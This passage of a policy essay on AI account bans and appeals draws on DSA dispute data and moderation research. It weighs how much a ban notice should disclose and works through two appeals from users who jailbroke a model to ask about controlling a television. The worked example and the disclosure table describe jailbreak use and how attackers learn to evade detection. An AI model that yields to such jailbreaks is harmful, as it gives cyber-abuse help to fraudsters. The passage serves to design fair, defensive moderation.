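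*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports similar problems at User Rights, the Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, and in 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review. Among disputes over restricted content where the reviewers needed to see that content, 66% of rulings rested on missing information. After a ruling, TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%.

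An outside body that reviews AI bans would therefore need access to the evidence and some assurance that the provider will follow its decision, both of which such bodies often lack. A provider could agree in advance to share the conversations behind a ban and to follow the ruling unless it can show a serious danger. It would need the user's consent to share them, but most people who appeal would presumably give it.

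### Do reasons and fairness change behavior?

Giving reasons may also reduce later violations. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who got an explanation for a removed post had lower odds of another removal than users who didn't. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over ones from bots. According to *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide from the Social Media Governance Initiative at Yale Law School, the study estimated that explaining every removal could make later removals 20% less likely.

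This study was observational, and its result may partly reflect that moderators who explain their decisions also run friendlier communities. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes newer research on about 10,000 Reddit users that had similar results and the same weakness. A randomized experiment on Facebook, which the Yale guide also describes, is better evidence of cause and effect. Users who received lessons about the rules in the week after a removal followed them slightly more often than other users and submitted fewer appeals.

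The effect of an explanation may also depend on the violation. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit and found that longer explanations sometimes backfired after serious violations, though only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstances it tested had a statistically reliable effect. The study counted users as compliant if they kept posting without repeated removals, a definition that also fits someone who has learned to avoid detection.

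Yale psychologist Tom Tyler has long argued that people follow rules more willingly when they think the authority treated them fairly, even if they lost. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 10,487 people who had recently broken Twitter's rules, matching their survey answers to their later violations. Within 90 days, 22% broke a rule again. Those who considered the process fair were less likely to reoffend, but the relationship was very weak, with a standardized coefficient of −0.05 (0 means no relationship). The model as a whole explained only 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

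The survey can't show that fairness caused even this small difference, and only 5.6% of the people who saw the invitation took part. It is more informative about what makes a process feel fair. Perceived fairness was more strongly related to features such as a clear explanation and a chance to give one's side (0.52) than to agreement with Twitter's decision (0.35).

For AI providers, the stronger argument for giving reasons is that an innocent user can't correct a mistake they don't know about. It would also be good if the teenager learned the rule.

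### How much to tell a banned user

A notice that helps an innocent user contest a ban can also help an attacker avoid the next one. The Yale guide says that many platforms once hid their rules for this reason, and argues that they lost legitimacy and trust as a result. A provider can publish its rules while keeping its detection methods secret, so the practical question is how much detail to give about each ban.

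| What the provider discloses | What an innocent user can do | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the account broke the policies | Guess | That the provider noticed something |
| The rule | Describe any work in that area | The general subject that drew attention |
| The rule and the conversation | Answer the actual accusation | Which activity drew attention, but not how |
| The rule, the conversation and the signal | Also point out a technical error | What to change next time |

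The third option seems best for most bans. Naming the conversation greatly helps someone with one account and 400 conversations, who would otherwise have to defend all of them. It helps a large criminal operation less. A group that tries a different approach on each of 20 accounts and loses 12 can learn a lot by comparing those 12 with the eight that survived, whatever the notices contain. A lone attacker who mixes harmful requests with ordinary ones would learn more from the notice, so a provider with reason to worry about this could name the project and the week instead of the exact message.

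A user banned because their account is linked to another one needs a slightly different notice, since there may be no offending conversation to cite. The provider could say that it believes the user also controls an account it banned earlier, without revealing that it matched a payment card or a device. An innocent person could then reply that they bought their laptop second-hand or share a card with a relative.

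Sometimes even the conversation has to stay secret, for instance during a police investigation. An outside reviewer is most valuable here, because they can examine evidence that the user can't see. Similarly, in some British national security cases, a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues on the person's behalf. The provider should still name the rule unless the police ask it not to, and should disclose more once the investigation ends.

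### A second reviewer, a deadline and limited access

The person who decides the appeal shouldn't be the one who imposed the ban, because people are often reluctant to look for their own mistakes. Article 20 doesn't expressly require a different person, and neither company's appeal page promises one. The review works best with new information, which the user's explanation can supply if the appeal form asks for it properly.

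The Yale guide recommends a text box or a series of questions rather than just an appeal button. Specific questions are probably better for AI bans. A 15-year-old may not know what to write in an empty box but can answer "Where did you get this prompt?" and "What did you do with the answer?" The fraudster can answer these questions too, but has to invent details that a reviewer can check against the record.

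Human review on this scale is expensive but possible. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. If each took 20 minutes to review, the company would need around 130 full-time reviewers. Many cases would take much less time, such as batches of appeals from obviously fake accounts, and software could sort the queue as long as a person made the decision.

A deadline for appeals would show whether the company had hired enough reviewers. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which is far too long for someone whose work depends on an AI system, and even the 11 days that log4j waited could ruin a project. A provider could promise that a person will read each appeal within a week and decide ordinary cases within two weeks. If it misses the deadline, it could move the late cases to the front of the queue and restore limited access in those with no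 sign of an attack on anyone. It shouldn't automatically restore every account, because criminals could then regain access by flooding the system with appeals.

Limited access during an appeal would reduce the harm of a mistaken ban. Someone accused of misusing a coding agent could get everyday chat back. Someone accused of fraud could misuse everyday chat too, so the provider could let them read and export old work but not ask for anything new. This carries little risk if the provider removes harmful answers from the export.

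### Two appeals about a television

Suppose a provider bans both the hobbyist and the fraudster for cyber abuse after each used a jailbreak to ask about taking control of a television. It tells each of them which rule it applied and which conversation prompted the ban. The hobbyist had pasted in error messages from one television on a home network. The fraudster, posing as a security tester, then asked for a script that tries common passwords on a list of 300 internet addresses.

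Both explain themselves on the same form. The hobbyist writes that the television is theirs and attaches a receipt. Receipts are easy to fake, so the reviewer asks for a photograph of the television displaying a short code the reviewer has just chosen, with the serial number visible. The reviewer can also check whether the model and software version match the error messages in the conversation. Someone who has lost the receipt could still pass these checks.

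The fraudster could also pass this test by buying the same television, so ownership is useful evidence but not conclusive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of innocent hobbyists and 20% of fraudsters could supply proof of ownership. If the reviewer initially thought an account was 70% likely to be malicious, this proof would lower the probability to about 37%, well below the 67% needed for a ban in the earlier example.

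Owning one television doesn't explain the other 300 addresses, however, so the reviewer asks the fraudster who gave permission to test them. A real security tester could name the client and send a signed letter of authorization listing the addresses. The reviewer should confirm it through the client's public switchboard, not through a phone number in the letter, which might belong to an accomplice. The fraudster can forge the letter but will have trouble getting the client to confirm it. The provider should allow for the few days a tester with a confidentiality agreement might need to get the client's consent.

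If the fraudster had asked only about one television and never mentioned the addresses, the appeal would probably succeed. This would be a false negative, but the provider would have had little evidence for the ban. It could still block dangerous answers and reopen the case if the list of addresses turned up later.

The reviewer can restore the account and withdraw the finding of cyber abuse, but leave a warning because the hobbyist did break the rule against jailbreaking. They should also tell the hobbyist which part of the appeal succeeded and how to ask about the television without a jailbreak.
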